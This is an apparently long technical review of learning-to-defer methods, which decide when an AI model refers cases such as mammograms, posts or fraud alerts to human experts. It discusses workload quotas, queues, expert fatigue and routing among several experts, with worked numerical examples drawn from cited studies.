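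The remedy is to collect readings made while a referral rule is in use. A hospital could start with a simple threshold, record how well radiologists read the exams they receive, and then refit the rule. It would also need to send them a small random sample of the other exams to learn how well they now read those. Verboom told Allegretto that her group was planning a prospective study. According to RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, she thinks such a trial is needed to measure how much reading time the Dutch rule would save.

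*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from records of people responding to AI output presented in different ways. The method estimates the result of each possible action, including choices about whether to refer a case, what to show the person and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. A designer can then choose the best actions for a given referral cost without retraining. In three tests, one of which used observed interactions between radiologists and AI, the resulting policies did as well as or better than the baselines.

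The method can't learn about presentations that are absent from the records. It also assumes that a person's response depends only on the case and what the system shows. A prevalence effect violates this assumption because it makes a radiologist's response to one mammogram depend on the others they have been reading.

### When the expert also sees the model's answer

Some systems show the expert the model's score when they refer a case. Whether this helps depends partly on how much of the model's information she already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

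Suppose that both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The second flag adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence will believe it is 83.1%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues study the mistake in a model where a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The precision of a source is one divided by the variance of its error, so more evidence means higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person's expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) without the AI. If she sees its answer and neglects the overlap, it is

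1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, seeing the AI's answer always helps the expert, even though she misuses it. Above one half, seeing it helps only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and λ at 0.67, the person's expected error is 0.500 without the AI. An AI with a precision of 0.5 raises her error to 0.507 if she ignores the overlap, but lowers it to 0.483 if she allows for it. If she ignores the overlap, an AI with a precision of 1 lowers her error to 0.482, and above a precision of about 1.10, the AI does better alone than she does with its help. Someone who used the information perfectly would never do worse with the AI's answer, so the harm comes entirely from double counting.

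In pure referral, the expert doesn't see the model's answer, so she can't double count it, and her past unaided readings are at least the right kind of evidence about her accuracy. If she does see the answer, those readings no longer reflect how she decides.

Referral may also select the cases on which showing the expert the model's answer is most harmful. An uncertainty rule refers cases on which the model's information is weak, and in Amin and colleagues' theory a weak AI does harm when overlap is high. They treat the AI's precision as constant across cases, so applying their result to referred cases is an extrapolation. It is consistent with the Serengeti experiment, though, where showing people the model's predictions on referred photographs made them less accurate.

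The result could be different for a radiologist who has the patient's history and earlier scans, because she and the model might each have much evidence that the other lacks. A hospital that wants to show her the model's score would need readings made with the score visible, to find out whether it helps and to fit a referral rule to the errors she makes when she sees it.

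## How does a limit on expert workload change the rule?

A radiologist can read only so many exams a day. The rules described so far refer every case on which the expert's advantage exceeds a fee, no matter how many there are. A department with a fixed staff instead has a workload budget, which limits how many cases the system may refer, so the system may have to skip some worthwhile referrals.

### The best rule under a quota

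Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, derived the best rule for any fixed model when the system may refer at most a fraction *b* of cases. Let *a*(*x*) be the advantage of referral on case *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. If every error counts the same, then

system accuracy = (model's accuracy on all cases) + E[*r*(*x*) · *a*(*x*)].

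The first term doesn't depend on the referral rule, so the designer only has to make the second as large as possible. Every referral uses the same amount of quota. If a rule refers a case with an advantage of 0.03 and keeps one with an advantage of 0.10, swapping them leaves the referral rate unchanged and gains 0.07. The best rule therefore ranks cases by advantage and refers from the top of the list until it fills the quota or the advantage reaches zero.

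The proof puts a charge on each referral and looks for the charge that makes the referrals fit the quota. The rule refers a case when *a*(*x*) > *t*, where *t* is the value of τ, zero or higher, that minimises

τ*b* + E[max(*a*(*x*) − τ, 0)].

At the minimum, the share of cases with an advantage above τ equals *b*, unless many cases tie at the cut-off. If the share with a positive advantage is below *b*, *t* is zero and part of the quota stays unused.

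The cut-off *t* measures the value of the expert's time in errors prevented per extra referral. If *t* is 0.04, staff for 1,000 more referrals would prevent about 40 errors, or somewhat fewer if *t* falls as the quota grows. A hospital can compare that with what the staff would cost. With several experts, each may have her own limit and therefore her own cut-off. A designer can fix *t* instead, as in the earlier rules with a referral fee, but then has to accept the resulting referral rate.

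The earlier example with four cases and a varying expert shows how much the ranking matters when the quota is small. The model's accuracy on the four cases was 0.98, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the expert's was 0.97, 0.99, 0.72 and 0.50.

| Referrals allowed | Mean accuracy, least confident first | Mean accuracy, highest advantage first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.7575 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.7625 | 0.81 |
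| 3 | 0.7975 | 0.81 (uses only two) |

With one referral allowed, a threshold rule sends case 4 and lowers accuracy, while ranking by advantage sends case 2 and raises it. The accuracy gap between the two rules is 0.0475, compared with 0.0125 when three referrals are allowed. A designer limited to a threshold rule would get better accuracy by leaving the single referral unused. When ranking by advantage, the advantage a case must exceed to be referred can be set anywhere from 0.02, the gain from referring the second-ranked case, to just under 0.14, the gain from referring the first.

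### When only the ranking has to be right

If the expert is equally accurate on every case, ranking by uncertainty and ranking by advantage put the cases in the same order. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, both rules refer case 4, and that single referral raises mean accuracy to 0.8575.

When a quota decides how many cases go to the expert, the model's confidence only has to rank the cases correctly and doesn't need to be calibrated. If an overconfident model reports 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 on cases 1 to 4, a quota of one still sends case 4. The designer doesn't need to know the expert's accuracy either, unless the quota is large enough to include cases that the model handles better. If the quota covers all four, case 1 should still stay with the model, but the designer can't tell that from the ranking alone. Okati and colleagues' baselines included a rule that always fills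 the quota with the least confident cases and another that stops when the model's confidence reaches the expert's average accuracy.

Calibration matters again once the expert's accuracy varies. Suppose the model is right on 60% of cases like A and 85% of cases like B, and the expert is right on 75% and 95%. The expert's advantage is 0.15 on A and 0.10 on B, so A should be referred first. If the model's confidences are 0.80 and 0.88, they still rank the two cases correctly by model accuracy, but the estimated advantages become −0.05 and 0.07, so B is referred first. Under a quota, a learned policy can therefore do worse than a plain threshold because it subtracts a badly scaled confidence from the expert's estimated accuracy.

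### Training the model for a particular quota

A quota also affects which model is best. Okati and colleagues start with a model trained on all cases. At each step, their algorithm sets aside the cases where the model's loss exceeds the human's by the most, up to a fraction *b* of the training set, and trains the model further on the rest. New cases arrive without a true label, so a second network learns to predict from the features which cases the algorithm would set aside.

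They illustrated the effect with 72 simulated data points and a model too simple to fit them all. The model alone had an average squared error of 0.0053, which fell to 0.0020 when it referred cases using the best rule for that model. Training the model and the rule together reduced the error to 0.0009. But when they combined the retrained model with the older rule, the error was 0.0031, higher than the 0.0020 they got without retraining. The same could happen if staff shortages suddenly halved a hospital's quota, because the model would have to decide cases that its training had left to the radiologists.

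The tests on recorded human answers used 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five crowd workers, and 10,000 Galaxy Zoo pictures. The jointly trained system reached the lowest error of any method, including plain ranking by confidence, when it could refer up to 80% of the tweets and up to 60% of the galaxies. This result is of little use to a department that can refer only 10% of its cases, because it compares each method's best result at much larger budgets. The setup also favoured the humans, because the true label was the most common human answer and the simulated expert's answer was drawn at random from the same votes.

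### Cases that arrive one at a time

Ranking cases requires having all of them first. Some of the baselines in these tests sorted all the test cases before choosing which to refer. A screening programme can do this if it collects a day's mammograms and processes them overnight, but an emergency department has to decide on each scan before it knows what will come next.

The usual substitute is a cut-off chosen on past cases so that the expected referral rate matches the quota. The actual rate drifts when the mix of cases changes. In an invented example, a cut-off refers 10% of routine cases and 60% of complex ones. If 20% of cases are complex, it refers 200 out of 1,000 cases a day, which is as many as the experts can read. If the share of complex cases rises to 30%, referrals rise to 250 a day, 50 more than the experts can read, and 250 unread cases accumulate over a five-day week. If the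 share falls to 10%, referrals fall to 150 a day, and the experts have time for 50 more.

Matching the average number of referrals to the expert's capacity isn't enough either, because cases arrive irregularly. In the simplest textbook queue, with one expert and random arrival and reading times, an average of 4 cases are waiting or being read when the expert is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when the expert is busy 95% of the time. If the quota equals the expert's full capacity, the queue grows without limit.

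In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) use an extreme example to show that reviewers can have enough capacity on average and still review every post too late. Posts arrive only in the first part of a period, and reviewers are available only in the last part, after users have stopped seeing the posts. Total capacity matches total demand, but no reviewer sees any post in time. The paper is about social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng write that platforms typically set two fixed cut-offs on estimated harmfulness and send the posts in between to reviewers. Fixed cut-offs overload the queue at busy times and waste reviewers' time at quiet ones.

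Their alternative makes the cut-off depend on the queue. When a post arrives, the system provisionally decides whether to keep or remove it and calculates the expected loss if nobody reviews that decision. This is the expected loss per period multiplied by the number of periods in which the post would attract views. The system refers the post if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 0.5, a post with an expected loss of 12 joins the queue if no more than 6 posts of its type are waiting, and one with an expected loss of 4 joins only if no more than 2 are. The queue length thus replaces *t*, and it adjusts without any forecast of arrivals or staffing.

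Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the upper bound on the rule's extra loss grows tenfold, while the extra loss from relying on the model alone or on humans alone can grow 100-fold. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

In Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the decision-maker is a language model that answers questions and reports one of several levels of confidence, for instance based on how many of its repeated answers agree. Referred questions wait for an expert, and each costs a fixed amount for every round it waits. The best policy refers a question when

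(cost of an error) × P(model is wrong) > marginal cost of referral.

The marginal cost is the review fee plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more question causes. Suppose an error costs 1, a review 0.02 and each round of waiting 0.01, and the expert finishes a review in half of the rounds. For the last question of the day, with *n* others already waiting, the formulas give a marginal cost of 0.03 + 0.02*n*. If nobody is waiting, the system should refer the question when the model's accuracy is below 97%. The threshold falls to 87% with 5 waiting and to 77% with 10. Earlier in the day, the marginal cost is at least as high, because another question also delays those that arrive later.

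Saketos and colleagues tested a learning version of this policy on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. It starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each confidence level and learns only from questions that experts have finished reviewing. To avoid relying on the model too early, it uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which leads to more referrals while evidence is scarce. On 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts cleared every referral before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower.

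Both studies assume that the expert is always right, so the advantage of referral equals the model's probability of error. Both rules are therefore uncertainty thresholds that change with the queue, and neither study tests what a learned policy would add. If the expert can make mistakes, the rule would have to compare the marginal cost with how much more likely she is than the model to be right, instead of with the model's probability of error.

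### Readers who tire

An expert's accuracy may also fall as she works through her referrals. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON to allow for this. In their simulation, the expert's accuracy first rises as she warms up. After *n* referred cases, once she has passed her peak, it is

*w*(*n*) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*))),

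where *w*_peak and *w*_base are the highest and lowest levels, *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, rises from 90% to 100% over the first 10 referrals, falls to 85% by the 75th and is about 72% at the 100th. Cases that the model decides don't tire the expert, and she recovers only between sessions.

FALCON treats each session as a constrained decision process, a series of choices in which each one can affect later ones and the total must stay within limits. Before each choice, it receives the current case and the number of cases the expert has already read. It earns a reward for every correct decision. To reach a coverage of about 40%, for example, the researchers required it to refer between 55% and 65% of cases. Training applies separate penalties for referring too many cases and too few, and raises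 whichever one is needed to bring the system back within the limits.

The researchers compared FALCON with four other learned methods on photographs, images labelled by emotion, and two sets of microscope images. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly its average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Dataset | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
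| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue, 4 classes) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K (emotions, 8 classes) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres, 3 classes) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON led at every level of coverage on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, they also trained and tested the methods under different patterns of fatigue. FALCON led by 0.8 points when the expert stayed fresh, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Dividing the cases beat using only the model or only the expert when fatigue was normal or rapid, but no division did so when the expert stayed fresh.

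All the human answers were simulated. One test used a decline measured in an earlier study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. But the researchers applied that decline to simulated answers on colon tissue, so the test doesn't show how radiologists would respond to FALCON.

Timing referrals well also gains little in the simulation, because the expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases she has already read. Any 50 referrals produce the same expected number of correct readings, whenever they come. For a given number of referrals per session, it is therefore best to refer the cases that the model is most likely to get wrong. A plain uncertainty ranking aims to select those cases, but the comparison didn't include one. FALCON probably leads mainly because it identified the model's errors better than the other methods did.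 Those methods learned from simulated experts who had labelled every case in a session and so made many errors late in it, which may explain why FALCON's lead grew with fatigue.

The same reasoning applies when the expert tires. Suppose she is right 95% of the time when fresh and 75% of the time after 100 cases, and the system will refer 100 cases in any event. Early in the session, a further case arrives on which the model is 85% accurate. Referring it adds one expert reading at 75% accuracy to the session's total and removes a model decision at 85%, a net loss of 10 points. The fresh expert would be more accurate than the model on this case, but she would then be slightly more tired for every later referral. The system should therefore judge each referral by her accuracy at the end of the session, even while she is fresh. Timing would matter if she recovered during quiet spells, which the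 simulation rules out, or if fatigue affected hard cases more than easy ones.

### Counting hours instead of cases

FALCON adds one unit of fatigue for every referred case, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some cases take more effort than others. A workload budget that counts cases also ignores this difference. Suppose 100 exams include 70 easy ones that take half a minute each and 30 hard ones that take two minutes each (invented figures), for a total of 95 minutes. If the model takes over 60 of the easy exams, the radiologist reads 60% fewer exams but saves only 30 minutes, or 32% of her time. The 38% saving in the Dutch screening simulation could also be smaller when measured in reading time.

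If the real limit is expert hours, the system should instead rank cases by advantage per minute of reading time. The derivation stays the same, except that each case uses up quota in proportion to its reading time *s*(*x*), so the system refers a case when *a*(*x*) > *t* · *s*(*x*). For example, two exams that take two minutes each and have an advantage of 0.08 each gain 0.16 in total, while one four-minute exam with an advantage of 0.12 gains less in the same time.

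When cases take different amounts of expert time, ranking them by uncertainty can fail even if the expert is equally accurate on every case. If the expert is right 90% of the time, referring a case where the model's accuracy is 0.60 improves expected accuracy twice as much as referring one where it is 0.75. But if the first case takes six minutes and the second takes two, the second gains more per minute and should go first.

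Lykouris and Weng let review time vary by type of post in their model, since a text post may be faster to review than a video. When a reviewer becomes free, their rule picks the type of post for which the number waiting multiplied by the speed of review is highest. The rule can use known speeds for each type, but a hospital would have to estimate reading times for the exams its rule refers. An average over all past exams would probably be too short, and a radiologist may also slow down when she receives only exams that were difficult for the model.

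## How should a system choose among several experts?

A threshold on the model's uncertainty determines when to refer a case but not to whom. That is enough when there is only one expert, but a department with three radiologists also needs a way to choose among them.

Verma and colleagues derive the best rule for a system in which every error counts the same. The system finds the expert most likely to be right on the case and refers the case to her, unless the model is more likely to be right. If experts charge different fees, the system picks the expert *j* with the highest value of

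P(expert *j* is right | *x*) − fee of expert *j*

and refers the case if this value exceeds the model's own probability of being right.

Suppose a model has a 0.80 probability of being right on a case, and three experts have probabilities of 0.78, 0.91 and 0.86. With no fees, the case goes to the second expert, for a gain of 11 percentage points. If she is away, it goes to the third, for a gain of 6. If only the first expert is on duty, the model should keep the case. The decision to refer depends on who is available, which a fixed threshold does not reflect. Fees can also change the choice. If the second expert charges 0.08 and the third 0.01, their values after fees are 0.83 and 0.85, and the case goes to the third.

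### One output per expert

Verma and colleagues extend the loss with an extra "refer" class by giving the network a separate "refer" output for each expert. The loss on one case is

−log *p*(*y*) − Σ 1{expert *j* was right} · log *p*(refer to *j*),

where the sum runs over the experts. At the optimum, each expert's output is her probability of being right divided by one plus the sum of these probabilities for all the experts. In the example the divisor is 1 + 0.78 + 0.91 + 0.86 = 3.55. The experts' outputs are 0.220, 0.256 and 0.242, and the output for the model's best answer is 0.225, so the second expert gets the case.

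The system estimates an expert's accuracy by dividing the network's output for that expert by one minus the sum of the outputs for all the experts. An error in one expert's output therefore changes the estimates for the others. Suppose the outputs for the first two experts are correct, but the network gives the third expert 0.05 too much and the classes 0.05 too little. The estimate for the first expert then rises from 0.78 to 0.95, and the estimate for the second rises from 0.91 to an impossible 1.11.

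Verma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts, one of which guessed on every image. As the researchers made the other three more accurate, the softmax system's estimate of the guessing expert's accuracy generally got worse, which could mislead a user into thinking that expert was better than chance. The one-versus-all version, which estimates each expert's accuracy separately, didn't have this problem.

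The main experiments used a pool of simulated experts that grew from two to ten, with increasingly accurate experts added. On skin lesions and galaxies, the one-versus-all system was always at least as accurate as the classifier alone, while the softmax system and an earlier mixture-of-experts method were sometimes less accurate. On hate speech, all three methods performed about equally well.

Better calibration didn't always mean better decisions. In another CIFAR-10 simulation, the pool consisted of identical copies of one expert. The gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy was about 2 points for the one-versus-all system and 4.5 for the softmax system. The one-versus-all system was more accurate than the softmax system with small pools but less accurate with 20 copies.

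Mao and colleagues generalise the softmax loss to a family of losses that allow a fee for each expert. Their guarantee weakens as the pool grows. With *J* experts, the single-expert bound of 2√2 · √ε becomes √2 · (*J* + 1) · √ε, where ε is again how far training ends from the lowest possible surrogate loss. For ε = 0.0001, the bound rises from about 3 percentage points with one expert to 6 with three and 16 with ten. This is only an upper bound, and a larger pool can also raise the best accuracy the system could reach. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) adds that these losses lack realizable consistency, so even when some classifier and referral rule together make no errors, minimising the losses may fail to find such a pair.

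Mao and colleagues used other networks as the experts in their experiments. They started with one large network as the only expert, then added a small one and a medium one.

| Dataset | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), no fees | 92.08% | 93.18% | 93.46% |
| CIFAR-10, no fees | 73.31% | 77.12% | 78.71% |
| House numbers (SVHN), with fees | 92.36% | 93.23% | 93.36% |
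| CIFAR-10, with fees | 73.70% | 76.29% | 76.43% |

Adding a second expert produced most of the gain. With fees included, a third added almost nothing, and its contribution was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Training the router separately

In two-stage training, the designer finishes training the classifier, then trains only a router that assigns each case to one of several fixed decision-makers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes the standard loss for this. The router has one output per decision-maker, and on each training case the loss gives more weight to decision-makers whose decisions would have a lower cost. A simple weight is one minus the cost. In the example without fees, the average weights would be 0.80 for the model and 0.78, 0.91 and 0.86 for the experts, and the router's outputs would converge to the same proportions.

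This approach suits teams whose members change, since a new expert requires a new router but not a new classifier. It also helps when half the team is absent, because a jointly trained classifier may be weak on the extra cases it then has to decide.

### Limited capacity and unequal costs

A rule that sends each case to the best expert can overload that expert. If one radiologist is better than the model and all her colleagues on every case, the rule sends her everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that instead assigns a batch of cases together, such as a day's work, and limits how many each expert receives.

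Two invented cases show why the system should look at the whole batch. Each expert has time for one case, and the table gives the probability of a correct decision.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A and then has to give case 2 to B. Mean accuracy is 0.775, compared with 0.90 for the opposite assignment. A penalty of between 0.05 and 0.30 for assigning a case to A would also lead to the better assignment, but the right penalty depends on who is working and which cases have arrived. DeCCaF takes the experts' capacity limits as input when it assigns the batch, so it doesn't need retraining when staffing changes.

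DeCCaF has a classifier, a model of the team and a solver that searches for the best assignment. The team model uses a case's features and an expert's identity to predict whether that expert would be right. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn shared habits from everyone's records and still adjust for individuals. It needs only one expert's decision on each training case, whereas the usual training data for several experts include every expert's decision on every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also notes that the theory behind earlier loss functions generally assumes such data are available, with no limit on the cost of collecting them.

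DeCCaF accounts for unequal costs by weighting each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. This works for choosing between experts on a single case, but the published method then sums the weighted probabilities over the batch as if every case mattered equally. If a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm 0.057, the average cost at stake is about 0.53 on an application with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.10 on one with a 5% chance. A small improvement on the first can be worth more than a large one on the second, so the assignment step should take this difference into account.

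The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. The training records contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1. "Separate profiles" is the one-versus-all method, fitted to each analyst's own decisions.

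| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | Separate profiles | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Separate profiles were no better than random assignment in three of the six settings. DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six, although its lead over random assignment in the top row could be due to chance. In the two settings with the lowest false-alarm cost, neither learned method could predict which analysts would be right. DeCCaF's gain in one of those settings probably came from choosing suitable cases for the classifier.

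The random baseline also randomly chose which cases the classifier handled, so it differs from a sensible threshold combined with a rota. The test shows that DeCCaF divides work better than chance, but not that it needs profiles of the analysts to do so.

### Experts absent from the training data

A system with one output per expert has no output for a doctor who joined after the system was trained. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small sample of her decisions. They suggest that a doctor could provide this sample by reading a few past cases before a shift.

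In one version, the designer trains a model of the average expert and then fine-tunes it on a sample of the new expert's decisions. In the other, a network turns the sample into a numerical summary of the expert, which the referral rule receives along with the case. An added attention mechanism gives more weight to past decisions on similar cases, so if the case is a picture of a car, the summary mainly reflects how well the expert classified cars.

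A rule built for the average expert can refer too many cases to a weak expert and too few to a strong one. This happened in a simulation with three experts who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases, because the rule referred the same cases regardless of who was on duty. The adaptive system referred nothing to the worst expert and referred the whole group of cases on which the model could only guess to the best.

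Tailor and colleagues then tested the method on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert always recognised one randomly chosen class, or five for traffic signs, and had a fixed chance of being right on the rest. The samples contained 50 decisions, or 140 for skin lesions. The adaptive systems were clearly more accurate than the average-expert rule when the experts had different specialities, and the gap narrowed as the experts became more alike. Half of the test experts had also appeared in training, so the results cover both familiar and new experts.

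When the system had no sample for an expert, it kept nearly 99% of the cases. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but if the model is weak on some of those cases, it would be safer to treat that expert as an average member of the team.

A warm-up sample would be hard to assemble for cancer screening. At six cancers per 1,000 exams, 140 ordinary exams contain about one cancer. A hospital could add more, but readers find a larger share of cancers when cancers are common, so the sample would probably overstate the newcomer's sensitivity in routine work.

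*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows the pool of experts to change and updates its deferral rule as cases arrive. However, the threshold in its experiment was set too poorly for a fair comparison.

### Consulting more than one expert

Asking several experts about the same case can be more accurate than asking only the best one. In a task with two possible answers, a majority vote of the three experts in the first example would be right with probability 0.94 if their errors were independent, compared with 0.91 for the second expert alone. But if the experts find the same cases hard, so that each weaker expert misses everything the stronger ones miss, the vote is right only when the third expert is. Its accuracy is then 0.86, which is lower than the second expert's alone.

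Having three experts vote on a case also uses more of the workload budget. If their errors are independent, the first reading gains 11 points and the other two together add about 3. Those two readings would do more good on two other cases if a single referral gained more than 1.6 points on each.

Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose how many experts to consult. The designer decides how often the consulted group may leave out the best expert, for example in 10% of cases. The system uses held-out cases to find a cut-off on estimated accuracy that keeps to this limit. It then consults every expert above the cut-off and takes a majority vote. Their first version chose groups that were much too large, because several experts are often right about the same case, but a corrected version chose groups of about the right size.

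They tested the vote with ten simulated experts on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a vote of the five highest-ranked experts. When only one or two experts reliably knew the answer, the others in the group of five outvoted them, and that group was right less than 80% of the time. The conformal groups were right about 90% of the time. With three or more such experts, the two methods did equally well. Sending the image to the highest-ranked expert alone would also have prevented outvoting, so this comparison doesn't show that a vote was needed.

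*One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) ranks the possible answers and the experts in one list and selects the top *k* instead of only the first. A designer still has to decide how to combine the answers, and the benefit depends on how much the experts' errors overlap. In their work on people-centred medical image analysis, Zhang and colleagues propose a network that merges weighted answers from several models and a clinician. They point out that most earlier methods for merging human and AI answers ignored the time and effort people spend.

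### A threshold with a rota

The simplest alternative is to use a threshold to decide whether to refer a case and a rota to decide who receives it. This needs no records of individual experts, and it handles absences and workload limits without a model. In the first example, a rota that assigns the case at random to one of the three experts has an expected accuracy of 0.85, which is 5 percentage points better than the model. Choosing the best expert would add another 6 points.

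*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) compared this arrangement with individual profiles, using the same bank applications and 50 simulated analysts. In each batch, the system declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to analysts until they reached their limits, and accepted the rest. One version assigned the referred applications to analysts at random. The other two used predictions of each analyst's errors, either assigning one application at a time or optimising the whole batch. The table gives the range of losses across settings, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05.

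| Analysts | Random assignment | Profiles, one case at a time | Profiles, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Strongly swayed by the model's score | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Relying on few features | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

Random assignment had the lowest loss in all 16 settings with the mixed team. The researchers suggest that the records contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. Profiles with whole-batch assignment beat random assignment in every setting for the last three types, whose habits may have been easier to learn.

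The model alone had a loss of 918, so referral with random assignment cut the loss by nearly a fifth for the mixed team. Across all the teams, using whole-batch profiles instead of random assignment raised the loss by at most about 6% and lowered it by at most about 5%. Profiles also helped the mixed team by bringing the false-alarm rates for older and younger applicants somewhat closer together. All the analysts were simulated, so real teams may differ more or less than these did.

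Routing cases by specialty improves on using a rota. A hospital already knows which doctors trained in paediatrics or read chest scans every day, so it can do this without estimating anything. Individual profiles then only need to detect differences between doctors with the same specialty. A hospital can also adjust the threshold to whoever is on duty. If only the first expert in the example is available, a threshold near her average accuracy would keep more cases with the model.

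### When individual profiles are worth the data

Profiles help most when experts are good at different kinds of case. If A is right on 95% of every kind of case and B on 85%, and each reads half the cases, accuracy is 90% however the system divides them. If A has spare time, the hospital should send her more cases, but it needs only each expert's overall accuracy to decide that. A detailed profile improves the division only if A's lead over B varies between kinds of case and the system can tell those kinds apart in advance.

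Even overall accuracy takes many decisions to measure. If one expert is right 91% of the time and another 86%, a hospital needs about 325 decisions from each before the gap is twice its typical sampling error. It needs about 3,250 from each to compare them separately on ten kinds of case. If 91% and 86% are sensitivities for cancer, only exams of patients with cancer can be used, and at six cancers per 1,000 exams each radiologist would have to read about 54,000 exams to reach 325.

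Few public datasets come close to these numbers. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues knew of only two real datasets suitable for training systems with several experts when they built FiFAR. One has 4,374 chest X-rays read by a team of 22. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd workers, who averaged 87 tweets each.

Individual profiles are therefore most likely to be worthwhile in work like fraud review, where each analyst makes thousands of decisions and the outcomes become known. A small screening team with few confirmed cancers per reader would do better with a threshold and a rota, or with a specialty list if its members have distinct training. For teams between these extremes, a team-wide model like DeCCaF's is a reasonable choice because it can rely on the team's shared habits when it has little data on one person.

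Assigning cases by expert profile can also distort how a hospital or bank judges its staff. Alves, Leitão and colleagues warn that a system may send the hardest cases to the best expert, whose measured accuracy then falls below that of colleagues with easier cases. They propose occasionally giving every expert randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining if the experts' habits change.

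## Which rule is easier to inspect, audit and regulate?

A hospital can state a threshold rule in one line of its protocol, such as "refer every exam with a score between 0.1 and 0.9". Anyone with access to the scores can check by hand whether the system followed it. If radiologists are overloaded, the hospital can narrow the range without retraining anything. The rule doesn't require records of each radiologist's error rate, which staff may not want their employer to keep. The designer sets only two numbers, so the rule is also unlikely to fit chance patterns in past cases. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy for these advantages.

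But the threshold is only the last step, applied to a score that usually comes from a large neural network. The protocol doesn't explain why one mammogram scored 0.03 and another 0.60. If the network has learned to recognise a type of scanner instead of the disease, an auditor will still find that the system referred every exam the threshold required.

The cut-offs can also be more arbitrary than they look, because many values can fit a small tuning set equally well, like the lower cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.12 in the earlier example. CoDoC selects one value by smoothing, but an auditor would learn more if the hospital also published the range of equally good values and the number of exams a year that fall within it.

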